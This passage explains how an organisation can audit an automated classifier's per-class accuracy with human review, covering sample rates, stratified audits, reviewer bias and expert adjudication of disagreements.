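A 1% audit adds little work and would catch a collapse within a few months, but it would take two years to detect a ten-point fall. A 10% audit would be much faster, but it would nearly double the 1,000 cases people already review each week. A ten-point fall adds ten errors a week, so an organisation has to decide whether detecting it sooner justifies hundreds of extra labels every week. If those errors do little harm, the 1% audit may be enough.

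A ten-point fall in one of 90 equal classes lowers the overall accuracy of the automated predictions by only 0.11 points, so monitoring that average won't catch it. Grouping similar classes helps only if they get worse together. If all the classes in a group of five fall from 90% to 80%, 110 labels for the whole group are enough to detect the change. If only one falls, the group's accuracy drops by two points, and detecting that takes about 2,400 labels, compared with 550 for auditing all five classes separately.

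The organisation can get by with fewer labels if it audits some classes more heavily than others. It can focus on classes just above the cut-off for review, classes where errors have serious consequences, and classes whose share of predictions or average score has recently changed. Every other class still needs a minimum audit rate, because accuracy on a class can fall without a change in its share of predictions or average score.

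If reviewers receive only listed classes, they soon learn which answers the model gives and can guess its prediction even when the screen hides it. Mixing unmarked audit cases into the same queue makes guessing harder, but reviewers then can't be told which cases the system has deferred. In an experiment by Bondi and colleagues, that information alone raised people's accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%.

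One ordinary reviewer's answer isn't reliable enough to settle an audit case. If the model and the reviewer are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they disagree on nearly a fifth of the cases, and about half of those disagreements are the reviewer's mistake. A second expert can decide these cases without being told which answer came from the model. The same expert should also check a few cases on which the reviewer and the model agree, since both can misread a blurred photograph in the same way.
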